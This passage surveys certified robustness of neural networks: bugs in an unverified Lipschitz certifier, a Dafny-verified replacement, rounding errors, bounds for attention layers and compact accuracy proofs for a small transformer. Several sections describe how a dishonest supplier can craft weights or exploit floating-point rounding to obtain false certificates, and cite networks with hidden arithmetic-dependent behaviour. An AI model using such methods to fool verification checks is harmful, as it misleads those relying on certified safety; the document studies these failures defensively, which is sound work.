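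To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last layer. These changes cancel, so they did not meaningfully change the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the program's estimates became very small. At a radius of 1.58, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

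This failure came from the normalisation bug, not from power iteration converging from below. Brau and colleagues discuss both problems but wrongly state that more than 98.42% of attacks succeeded. The correct figure is 86.82% of the test set.

The second flaw was in how the program compared scores. It was supposed to exclude only the winning class from the list of rivals, but it excluded every class that tied with the winner. If all scores were equal, no rivals remained and the program certified the output at any radius, even though the smallest change could alter the answer. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

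Only the third flaw came from rounding. In a toy network with two weights of about ±1.2·10⁻³⁸, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every output at every radius. The Dafny certifier gave 7.3·10⁻¹² for the same network. The correct value is about 2.4·10⁻³⁸, so the certifier's bound is sound but extremely loose. It is so loose because Heron's method starts at 1 here and stops once a step changes the guess by no more than 10⁻¹¹.

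### Results on honest and dishonest models

Tobler and colleagues then compared the two programs on models they had trained for robustness in the normal way. The unverified figures in the table follow from the differences they report.

| Data set | Radius | Time for the norms | Certified, Dafny | Certified, unverified | Verified accuracy, Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% |
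| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% |

The MNIST result needed 11 rounds of Gram iteration, and further rounds did not improve it. The other two models used 12. On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images could be robust at this radius, so at most 1.72% of the images were robust but not certified. The CIFAR-10 calculation took much longer mainly because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images.

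On these models, the unsound estimate was nearly right, so either program would have given someone training a model almost the same rough idea of its robustness. But the estimate gave no protection against someone who chose the weights to make the estimate wrong. Fixing the bug would stop that attack, but power iteration would still not prove an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues therefore consider the original program adequate for training and recommend a verified certifier for models in safety-critical or security-critical use.

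Their certifier accepts only dense networks, in which each layer multiplies its whole input by one weight matrix. The networks must also use ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and have no bias terms. The researchers expect biases to be easy to add. Attention would require a new proof because the attention matrix changes with the input. The guarantee is also limited to networks that compute with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

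### Rounding inside the network

Murray showed that this gap can make certificates from the Dafny certifier false. Rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant. For each of the three models, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that the network classified differently despite a certificate that this could not happen. The radii were between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the radii in the table above, a search around the certified test images found no counterexample.

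A dishonest supplier can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The altered model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

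The models don't need unusual weights if an attacker can exploit the hardware. Murray cites Szász and colleagues (2025), who built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic.

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and adds separate allowances for rounding. For an input x and a radius ε, the certifier requires

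computed margin > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ does the same for every input within ε of x. Both use the standard result that rounding changes a sum of n products by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier carries these error bounds from layer to layer using the operator norms of the weight matrices. It also checks that no number can overflow.

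The same kind of error bound makes exact fractions unnecessary for the slowest part of Gram iteration. Murray computes each matrix product in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, bounds its error and adds that bound to the allowance for truncation. On the three image models, the resulting norm bounds differ from those computed with exact fractions by less than one part in ten billion. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program is not verified, so this method is faster but lacks the assurance that Dafny provides.

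Allowing for rounding reduces the share of test inputs the certifier can accept. The last column shows how much of this loss Murray recovered by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual rounding error at x and the size of the intermediate results.

| Model | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case allowance | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
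| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from inputs that are long relative to the radius, not from the network's size. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The input is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters, where a model with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 points.

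Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates described above, including those for the altered models. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹ and the error bound becomes useless once n·u reaches about 1. For a transformer of width 4,096, n·u would be 2. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in more accurate 32-bit arithmetic. Murray leaves the analysis of this case to future work. The theory also requires activation functions that floating-point arithmetic computes exactly. This holds for ReLU but not for softmax, whose exponentials and divisions introduce rounding errors.

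## From weight norms to a bound on the whole attention layer

Gram iteration bounds the norms of an attention head's fixed weights, but a bound on the whole head must also account for the size of the attention matrix P and how fast P changes with the input, both of which appear in the head's derivative.

### The derivative of one head

Write M for the query–key matrix, from here on with the division by √d_k included, and W for the value–output product W_V·W_O. The head computes P·X·W, where softmax turns each row of X·M·Xᵀ into a row of P. If the tokens move from X to X + E, with E very small, the output changes by

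P·E·W + D·X·W,

where D is the change in P. The first term is the effect of moving the values while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of shifting attention among the old values.

Each token acts once as a query and once as a key, so the scores change by E·M·Xᵀ + X·M·Eᵀ. Multiplying row i of this change by the softmax Jacobian J_i = diag(p_i) − p_i·p_iᵀ, where p_i is row i of P, gives row i of D. We can measure E by its Frobenius norm, which treats all its entries as one long vector, and apply ‖A·B‖_F ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖_F to each product. The local Lipschitz constant at X is then at most

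‖W‖·(‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖M‖·max_i ‖J_i‖).

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) proves this bound for a head without its output matrix, so W_V appears there in place of W.

As an example, take M to be the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), W the identity, and the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then P has norm 1 and each of its rows has entries 0.881 and 0.119 in some order, so both softmax Jacobians have norm 0.210. The bound is 1 + 2·3.257·0.210 = 2.368. The full 4 × 4 Jacobian of the head has norm 1.657, so the bound is 43% too high. It would be exact only if a single E were the worst case for every factor at once and the two parts changed the output in the same direction.

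P and the softmax Jacobians need bounds of their own.

### The norm of the attention matrix

Every row of P sums to 1, so the row–column bound √(r·c) reduces to

σ1(P) ≤ √(largest column sum of P).

P maps the all-ones vector to itself, so its norm is at least 1. Each column of P sums to the total attention that one token receives, and *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) proves that the norm equals 1 only if all of these sums are 1.

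| Attention pattern | True norm | Frobenius norm | √(largest column sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token attends equally to all n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 1 | √n | 1 |
| All tokens attend only to one | √n | √n | √n |
| Causal averaging, n = 1,024 | 1.6 to 1.83 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

In causal averaging, token i attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, so row i of the attention matrix C has i entries of 1/i. For 1,024 tokens, the squared Frobenius norm and the first column sum are both 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,024 = 7.51. Both bounds keep growing with the length of the text, but the true norm stays below 2. This is because (I − C)·(I − C)ᵀ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − 1/i, so ‖I − C‖ < 1 and ‖C‖ ≤ ‖I‖ + ‖I − C‖ < 2. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) finds the same averaging structure, named after Hardy, in causal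 attention more generally. The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix don't give an upper bound on its norm, because they are its diagonal entries and the largest is 1.

Gershgorin's theorem on the Gram matrix usually improves on the row–column bound, but for attention it gives the same value, because P·1 = 1 makes the row sums of PᵀP equal the column sums of P. Rescaling the discs can tighten the bound, and since PᵀP has no negative entries, the best weights bring it down to the true norm. Computing the bound for each choice of weights takes only two matrix–vector products, without forming PᵀP. For causal averaging, giving token j the weight 1/√j yields the 1.83 in the table.

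In trained models, the size of the column sums depends on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the total attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) traces them to softmax, which makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head must assign attention even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose each of 1,024 tokens gives 60% of its attention to the first. That column sums to about 614, and the bound is √614 ≈ 24.8. The norm is at least the length of the column, 0.6·32 = 19.2, so with a strong sink it does grow like √n, and a better inequality could not remove much of that growth.

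### The softmax Jacobian

Row i of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has p_i·(1 − p_i) on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries add up to the same number. The matrix is symmetric, so Gershgorin's theorem applies to it directly and gives

‖J‖ ≤ max_i 2·p_i·(1 − p_i) ≤ 1/2.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves this and the matching result for other ways of measuring length. Many earlier papers used the constant 1, which is sound but twice as large as necessary. Nair also cites one that used 1/4, which is unsound because the norm is exactly 1/2 for two tokens with equal weights. With more than two tokens, the norm only approaches 1/2, as two of the weights approach one half and the others approach zero. Nair perturbed the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from a question-answering benchmark and found that the attention weights changed by up to 0.4999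 times the change in scores for GPT-2 and 0.4995 times for Qwen3-8B.

The bound of 1/2 is a worst case, and most rows are far from it. If attention is uniform, J is 1/n times a projection and its norm is 1/n. Gershgorin's bound is just under 2/n, which is within a factor of 2. The Frobenius norm is √(n − 1)/n, which is too large by a factor of about √n.

Yudin and colleagues tighten the bound with the two largest weights in the row, p₁ and p₂:

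‖J‖ ≤ p₁·(1 − p₁ + p₂).

Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the refined bound never exceeds Gershgorin's. It is exact for uniform attention and for two tokens. For the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the true norm is 0.388, the refined bound is 0.400 and Gershgorin's is 0.5. Yudin and colleagues tested the bounds on ViT-L, an image classifier built from attention layers, using ImageNet photographs. The mean relative error was 0.035 for the refined bound, 0.85 for Gershgorin's and 20.19 for the largest weight p₁, which is also a valid bound. Finding the two largest weights in each row takes almost no time, so there is little reason to use anything else when P is available.

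The norm of J is small both when attention is spread evenly over many tokens and when it is concentrated on one. A sink therefore raises one part of the head's bound, ‖P‖, while lowering the other, ‖J_i‖, for the rows that attend to it. But the bound uses the maximum of ‖J_i‖ over all rows, and that maximum is near 1/2 if even one token splits its attention about equally between two others.

### Why there is no global constant

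The factor ‖X‖² is unbounded if token vectors can have arbitrarily large norms, so this bound gives no finite constant that holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample showing that no such constant exists.

Tokens that are single numbers are enough to show that the derivative of attention can be arbitrarily large. If one token is at 0, all its scores are 0, so it attends equally to all n tokens, wherever the others are. The derivative of its output with respect to its own position is then 1/n plus M times the variance of the tokens, which grows without limit as the others move apart.

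With M = 1, W = 1 and tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the first token's output is 0 and the derivative of that output with respect to the token's position is 6,667. If the token moves to 0.1, its scores with the other two become 10 and −10, so nearly all its attention goes to the token at 100 and its output rises to 99.995. Kim and colleagues also show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not fix the problem.

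*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) shows that such arrangements are exceptional. As all the tokens in almost any fixed arrangement are scaled up together, each row of P concentrates on a single token exponentially fast and the softmax Jacobians vanish. Only the first part remains, so the local constant tends to at most √n·‖W_V‖. The exceptions are arrangements with ties for the highest score, as with the token at 0. Random text will practically never produce one exactly, but a certificate meant to hold for every input has to cover the inputs close to them.

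### Replacing the dot product

One way out is to change the mechanism. Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, in which the score of a pair of tokens is minus the squared distance between query and key:

score = −‖x_i·W_Q − x_j·W_K‖² / √d_k, with W_Q = W_K.

In the counterexample with unit weights, the token at 0 now gives the tokens at ±t a score of −t² and itself a score of 0. Its attention to them decays like e^(−t²), faster than t² grows, so the variance under its attention weights stays bounded. That variance is 2·t²·e^(−t²)/(1 + 2·e^(−t²)), which never exceeds 0.463. The tied weights are necessary, because L2 attention with separate query and key weights has no global constant either.

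For n tokens, the corresponding maximum is the φ that solves φ·e^(φ+1) = n − 1. It grows slowly, from 0.463 at n = 3 to 4.44 at n = 1,024. The bound of Kim and colleagues depends on the length of the text through the factor √n·(4φ + 1), which is about 600 at 1,024 tokens. Its other factors are weight norms and 1/√d_k. The bound holds for token vectors of any size.

The printed Euclidean formula needs a correction to its weight norms. Each head multiplies its values by W_Q·W_Qᵀ, so its ‖W_Q‖ should be squared, but the formula has only the first power. With a single token, W_Q = 2 and all other weights equal to 1, the layer returns 4x, while the formula gives a constant of 2. The version for the largest absolute entry has both factors.

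L2 attention can be used when training a new model, but it cannot provide a provable bound for an existing model that uses dot-product attention, as nearly all language models do.

### Limiting the inputs

The other approach keeps dot products and gives a constant that holds only for tokens of length at most R. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs.

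Substituting ‖X‖² ≤ n·R² and ‖J_i‖ ≤ 1/2 into the general bound gives a second part that grows in proportion to n. A more careful estimate reduces this growth to √n. The √n bound is derived below from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is not a published theorem.

Let x_i and e_i be row i of X and of E. Moving token i by e_i changes its query, which changes output i by e_i·M·(Xᵀ·J_i·X)·W. The matrix in parentheses is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the probabilities p_i, and its norm is at most R² because every token vector has norm at most R. Over all rows, the queries therefore contribute at most R²·‖M‖·‖W‖·‖E‖_F, regardless of the text's length.

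As keys, the moving tokens change output i by the sum over j of

p_ij·(x_i·M·e_jᵀ)·(x_j − m_i)·W,

where m_i is the average token under p_i. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the length of this sum is at most R²·‖M‖·‖W‖·√(Σ_j p_ij·‖e_j‖²). When we square these lengths and add them over all i, each ‖e_j‖² ends up multiplied by the sum of column j. With c for the largest column sum, the local constant is at most

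‖W‖·(√c + R²·‖M‖·(1 + √c)).

All of this also holds under a causal mask. Since c is at most n, replacing it with n gives a bound for every input in the ball. Also replacing the remaining 1 with √n gives ‖W‖·(√n + 2·√n·R²·‖M‖), which is the bound Yudin and colleagues prove for this case.

Castin and colleagues were the first to get √n growth. Their theorem, in the notation used here, is

L ≤ √3·‖W_V‖·(‖M‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2),

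and with a causal mask n + 1 takes the place of 4n + 1. For n = 1,024, R²·‖M‖ = 10 and value weights of norm 1, it gives 1,110, or 557 with the mask. The bound of Yudin and colleagues gives 672 and the derivation above 362.

A better proof could improve the constants but not the √n. Castin and colleagues construct inputs whose tokens lie on a line through the origin, with one token at one end and the rest clustered elsewhere on the line. These inputs show that when W_V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant over the ball is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n ≤ 1 + e^(2·R²·γ). Here γ is the larger of the size of M's most negative real eigenvalue and one eighth of its largest real eigenvalue. In pretrained GPT-2 and BERT, R²·γ is between about 100 and 1,000, so the condition holds for text of any practical length.

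Another bound, ‖W_V‖·(1 + 3a)·e^(2a) with a = R²·‖M‖, does not depend on n. For a = 10 it is about 15 billion times ‖W_V‖, and it is smaller than the bound that depends on n only for texts of more than 10¹⁷ tokens.

The same measurements imply that R²·‖M‖ is at least 100 in these models, because it is at least as large as R²·γ. At 1,024 tokens, even the smallest of the usable bounds above therefore exceeds 3,300 times ‖W‖ for a single head.

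### Growth on real text

Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, and in GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4). At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the constant, whereas √n growth would quadruple it. The same layers did show √n growth on inputs built to be difficult.

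In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. The norm of GPT-2's tokens after normalisation seems to correlate with text length, so R was changing with n.

These measurements come from power iteration on the layer's Jacobian, so each may be too low, and they describe typical passages. They are a reason to think that worst-case bounds are pessimistic for ordinary text, but a certificate cannot rely on n^(1/4).

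### What layer normalisation contributes

In practice, the limit R comes from the normalisation step before attention in most transformers. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each token's vector by its length, multiplies it by √d and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor. Its output is never longer than √d times the largest factor in absolute value. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned shift, so its limit is larger by at most the length of that shift. For GPT-2's width of d = 768 and factors of 1, R is 27.7. R can therefore be computed from the weights without any assumptions about the text.

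But normalisation also has a derivative, which is large for short vectors because normalisation divides by the length. For RMSNorm with factors of 1, the derivative has norm √d/‖x‖. At width 768 this is 5.5 for a vector of length 5 and 277 for one of length 0.1. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) notes that LayerNorm has no global Lipschitz constant for this reason. Implementations usually add a small constant such as 10⁻⁵ under the square root, which caps this norm for RMSNorm at about 316. A certificate for the whole block needs either that cap or a proof that the incoming vectors are not short.

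Havens and colleagues avoid the issue by training with a different step, which shortens vectors longer than √d to length √d and leaves shorter ones unchanged. This step never increases the distance between two vectors, and it still limits R.

### Several heads and the shortcut

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the sum of the heads' bounds is a bound for the layer. Castin et al. and Yudin et al. both use this rule. The sum can be much larger than the layer's true norm. Suppose 12 heads each read and write their own block of coordinates, and each head's P and W have norm 1. For fixed attention weights, the heads' bounds add up to 12, but the layer's true norm is 1.

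Another way to combine the heads is to bound their concatenated outputs before applying the output matrix. If the output of head h changes by at most L_h times the change in the input, the concatenated vector changes by at most √(L_1² + L_2² + …) times the change in the input. Multiplying this factor by the norm of the whole output matrix gives a bound for the layer. For 12 heads with equal constants, the factor is √12, or about 3.5, times the constant for one head. Kim and colleagues combine heads this way in their L2 attention bound.

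Havens and colleagues treat the first part of the derivative exactly. With every P held fixed, the layer together with its shortcut is one linear map on all n·d numbers of the input,

E → E + P_1·E·W_1 + P_2·E·W_2 + …,

and they compute the norm of this map. It accounts for heads that cancel or work in separate directions, and for any cancellation with the shortcut. They report that it was essential to their results, since the usual sum, 1 + Σ ‖P_h‖·‖W_h‖, was much looser. The map is too large to write out, so they estimate its norm by power iteration.

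### From one input to its neighbourhood

Several of these bounds use P, X or c at one particular input, so they limit the derivative only at that input. Extrapolating from them can badly underestimate how much the output changes, as the tokens at 0, 100 and −100 show. When the first token is at 0.1, almost all of its attention is on the token at 100, and the head's derivative has a norm of only about 1.5. If that norm held nearby, moving the token by 0.1 would change the output by at most 0.15, but moving it back to 0 changes the output by 100.

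Yudin and colleagues correctly remark that their bound extends to a neighbourhood of X by continuity, but continuity alone doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood is or how much the bound must rise within it. Certifying a radius requires knowing both. Luo and colleagues list several other local bounds for attention, and a reader has to check whether each one covers a whole ball or only its centre. The theorem of Castin and colleagues covers a whole ball, of radius R around the origin, but gives the same bound for every text in that ball.

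Havens and colleagues bound the neighbourhood of one text directly. They avoid derivatives and split the actual change in the output. If X′ is any input with ‖X′ − X‖_F ≤ ε, then for one head

output change = P(X)·(X′ − X)·W + (P(X′) − P(X))·X′·W.

The first term is at most ε times the norm of the linear map for fixed attention. In the second term, the norm of X′·W is at most ‖X·W‖ + ε·‖W‖. The scores change by at most ε·(‖M·Xᵀ‖ + ‖X·M‖ + ε·‖M‖), where ε·‖M‖ accounts for pairs in which both tokens move. Havens and colleagues take softmax to be 1-Lipschitz, so the change in P has the same bound. Multiplying this bound by the one on X′·W and adding the bound on the first term gives a bound for every X′ within ε. With Nair's constant of 1/2, the bound on the second term would be half as large.

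For the three tokens with the first at 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4,000, or 2,000 with the better constant. The true change can be about 100, so the bound is loose, but it is large enough to cover the jump.

This bound only compares X′ with X, so it is weaker than a local Lipschitz constant, which must hold for any two points in the ball. It is enough for a certificate because the margin is measured at X. The answer stays the same if the margin exceeds √2 times the bound.

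Havens and colleagues found that, for small ε and short inputs, the bound was close to the largest change gradient ascent could produce. They then certified small image transformers, trained with limited weight norms, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the results with those from α,β-CROWN, a general verification program. The table gives the share of images certified and correctly classified.

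| Model | Radius | Havens and colleagues | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.02 | 29.1% | 41.2% |
| 3 layers | 0.05 | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| 5 layers | 0.02 | 27.6% | 44.7% |
| 5 layers | 0.05 | 8.3% | failed |

With three layers, their method took 0.055 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 6.7. With five layers, the times were 0.094 and 20.4 seconds, and with six, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. The two methods certify partly different images. A separate test with three layers and a radius of 0.05 tried their method first and then α,β-CROWN on the remaining images. This certified 20.0% of the images, compared with 14.4% for α,β-CROWN alone.

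The percentages for the fast bound depend on norms from power iteration, which can underestimate them. The unnecessary factor of 2 for softmax leaves some slack in the second term, but for small ε most of the bound comes from the first term, where an underestimated norm directly lowers the certified bound. For single weight matrices and their products, Gram iteration would give guaranteed upper bounds instead. The linear map for fixed attention has n·d rows and columns, too many for Gram iteration at the size of a language model. The sound replacement there is the looser sum over heads, with each ‖P_h‖ replaced by the square root of the largest column sum of P_h.

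## Tightness against compute in proofs about a small transformer

Certificates for image transformers cover small changes to one input at a time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on a much smaller model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. It presents 102 versions of the proof, some of which replace an exact matrix calculation with a bound that takes less compute. Comparing versions shows how much certified accuracy each of these bounds loses.

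### The task and the model

The model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one attention layer, one head, a width of 32, and no feed-forward layers or normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starts, each on 384,000 random inputs, which is less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs. The copies' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

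The "mechanistic interpretability" in the title means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs. In this network, the head attends from the last position mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight before normalisation by about 3.4. The last token's own vector also bypasses the head and reaches the output directly, but it has little effect there.

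### Proof length as the cost of a check

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns a number above a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The second is the record of running that program on one model. The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of floating-point operations in the run.

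A proof's length includes only the computation needed to check it. Finding a useful hint may take far longer, as long as the program can confirm the hint quickly. Some of the proofs use a table of hints that took more computation to find than testing every input would have. Similarly, when a proof uses a singular value decomposition, the length includes the operations needed to confirm the decomposition but not those needed to find it.

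The program runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave accounting for rounding errors to future work. Their results are therefore proofs about real-number arithmetic, with a small gap remaining.

### From all inputs to pairs of tokens

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 141 trillion.

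A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. A convexity argument shows that if the model is right on every input made up of the maximum, the last token and copies of one other token, it is also right on inputs that mix several other tokens. The program therefore only needs to check triples of tokens. Their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so this is the cubic proof. It takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and still certifies 95.3%.

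The remaining proofs go through each pair of maximum token and last token. For each pair, the program takes the worst case over all inputs whose other tokens are at least a given gap below the maximum. It counts inputs with a closer runner-up as wrong. The hint table supplies the gaps, which are usually between 1 and 5.

Assuming the worst about two quantities separately can waste a lot. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but may only loop over two variables at a time. If f is k(y) and g is −k(y), the sum is always zero, but adding the separate minima gives the smallest value of k minus the largest. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of f over x into the second term before minimising:

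min (f + g) ≥ min over y, z of (average of f over x + g) + min over x, y of (f − average of f over x).

In the example, this gives exactly zero. The inequality holds for all f and g, and it works well when f depends mostly on y.

### The score matrix and its error term

The score that a last token q gives to a token k is, apart from small effects of position, an entry of the 64 × 64 matrix

T = E_q·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Eᵀ,

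divided by √32. The rows of E_q and E are the vectors of the 64 tokens, with position vectors added. In the model that Gross and colleagues examine most closely, the largest singular value of T is about 7,440 and the second is just under 15. T is therefore almost a matrix of rank one. Its top left singular vector is nearly constant, so every last token gives nearly the same scores, and its top right singular vector rises steadily with the number.

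Multiplying out T takes a number of operations proportional to v²·d, where v is the size of the vocabulary and d the width. To avoid this, the proof splits each factor into one or two leading rank-one pieces and a remainder. Expanding the product gives 35 terms of rank one, which the program can compute exactly, and one error term

M = E_q′·W_Q′·W_K′ᵀ·E′ᵀ,

where the primes mark the remainders. M is a product of four matrices with no obvious structure.

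Softmax doesn't change when the same number is added to every score in a row. The proof therefore needs a bound on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of M, rather than on the entries themselves.

The operator norm gives one. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The difference between entries i and j of row q is

M_qi − M_qj = e_qᵀ·M·(e_i − e_j).

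The vector e_i − e_j has length √2, so M·(e_i − e_j) has length at most √2·σ1(M). Each entry of M·(e_i − e_j) is the difference between entries i and j in a row of M. No entry of a vector is larger in absolute value than the vector's length, so this difference is at most √2·σ1(M). A matrix whose only non-zero row is (1, −1) attains this bound, since its norm is √2 and the difference is 2.

The table compares several bounds for the same model. The last column converts each bound into steps between neighbouring numbers. One step changes the leading part of T by about 6.9, so an error of that size could cancel the attention advantage a number has over the one just below it.

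| Bound on the largest difference in a row of M | Value | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| √2 × operator norm of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| √2 × Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 2.5 |
| √2 × product of the four operator norms | 43 | 6.2 |
| √2 × product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 396 |
| Row-difference inequality | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| The same, with two leading pieces removed from every factor | 5.67 | 0.8 |
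| Row-difference inequality, recursive form | 97 | 14 |

The Frobenius product overestimates the true value by a factor of nearly 1,500. Using the norm of M instead of its row differences multiplies the bound by 5.8, using the product of the factors' norms instead of the norm of their product multiplies it by another 4, and replacing operator norms with Frobenius norms multiplies it by another 64. On average over the 151 models, the Frobenius norm of a single factor is 2.6 to 2.9 times its operator norm, and four such ratios multiply to 57.

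A bound of 396 steps is useless because the numbers only go up to 63. No input has a maximum far enough above the others for us to prove that the head attends to it.

### The row-difference inequality

Gross and colleagues get a better result from an inequality that they call the max row-diff trick. For two matrices A and B, let d_k be the largest entry in row k of B minus the smallest. Then every difference between two entries in the same row of A·B is at most

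the largest value, over all rows r of A, of Σ_k |A_rk|·d_k.

The proof takes one line. The difference between entries i and j of row r is

(A·B)_ri − (A·B)_rj = Σ_k A_rk·(B_ki − B_kj),

and each bracket lies between −d_k and d_k, so each term is at most |A_rk|·d_k.

For example, let A have rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let B have rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Their product AB has rows (5, 5) and (−2, 4), so the largest difference within a row is 6. The differences within the rows of B are 1 and 3. Combining these with the rows of A gives bounds of 3·1 + 1·3 = 6 and 0·1 + 2·3 = 6, so the inequality is exact here. The norm of AB is 7.28, which gives a bound of 10.3, and multiplying the Frobenius norms of A and B leads to a bound of 16.7.

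The inequality gives a tighter bound than the operator norm in this case, and for M, because it bounds the difference directly. Adding 100 to every entry in a row of B doesn't change the differences within any row of the product, or the bound, but it makes the norm of B much larger. The operator norm also allows for the worst combination of all tokens, while the proof compares only two tokens in one row. M has an operator norm of nearly 7.6, although its largest entry is just over 1.

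The inequality can be loose because it ignores the signs of A's entries and allows a different worst pair of columns for each row of B. If A and B are both the same symmetric 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix, scaled to entries of ±1/8 so that its norm is 1, the inequality gives a bound of 2, while √2 times the norm of the product is 1.41. But the bound is never worse than the Frobenius norm bound, √2·‖A‖·‖B‖_F. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since each d_k is at most √2 times the length of row k of B.

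The program can multiply out all, some or none of a product of four matrices. At these dimensions, computing all of M takes about 229,000 multiplications. Multiplying only three factors, then applying the inequality to the result and the fourth, takes about 100,000, and this kind of split gives the bound of 7.94. The recursive form multiplies no matrices together. It starts with the vector of row differences of the last factor and multiplies it by the absolute values of the other three in turn, which takes about 4,000 multiplications. Squaring every entry for the four Frobenius norms takes roughly 6,000, and the recursive bound, 97, is 28 times tighter than the Frobenius bound.

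A bound of 97 is still very loose. It corresponds to about 14 steps, and only about 40% of inputs have every number either equal to the maximum or at least 14 below it. The proof certifies 29% accuracy for this model when it uses the recursive form for the scores and the simple form for the direct path.

### Certified accuracy against operations

The next table gives averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. "Singular values only" is the version without row differences.

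| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Pairs, with the matrices multiplied out | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| The same, without the averaging step | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank scores, row differences | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Low-rank scores, singular values only | 0.284 | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path, row differences | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.000003 | 2²¹ |
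| Recursive row differences for the scores | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

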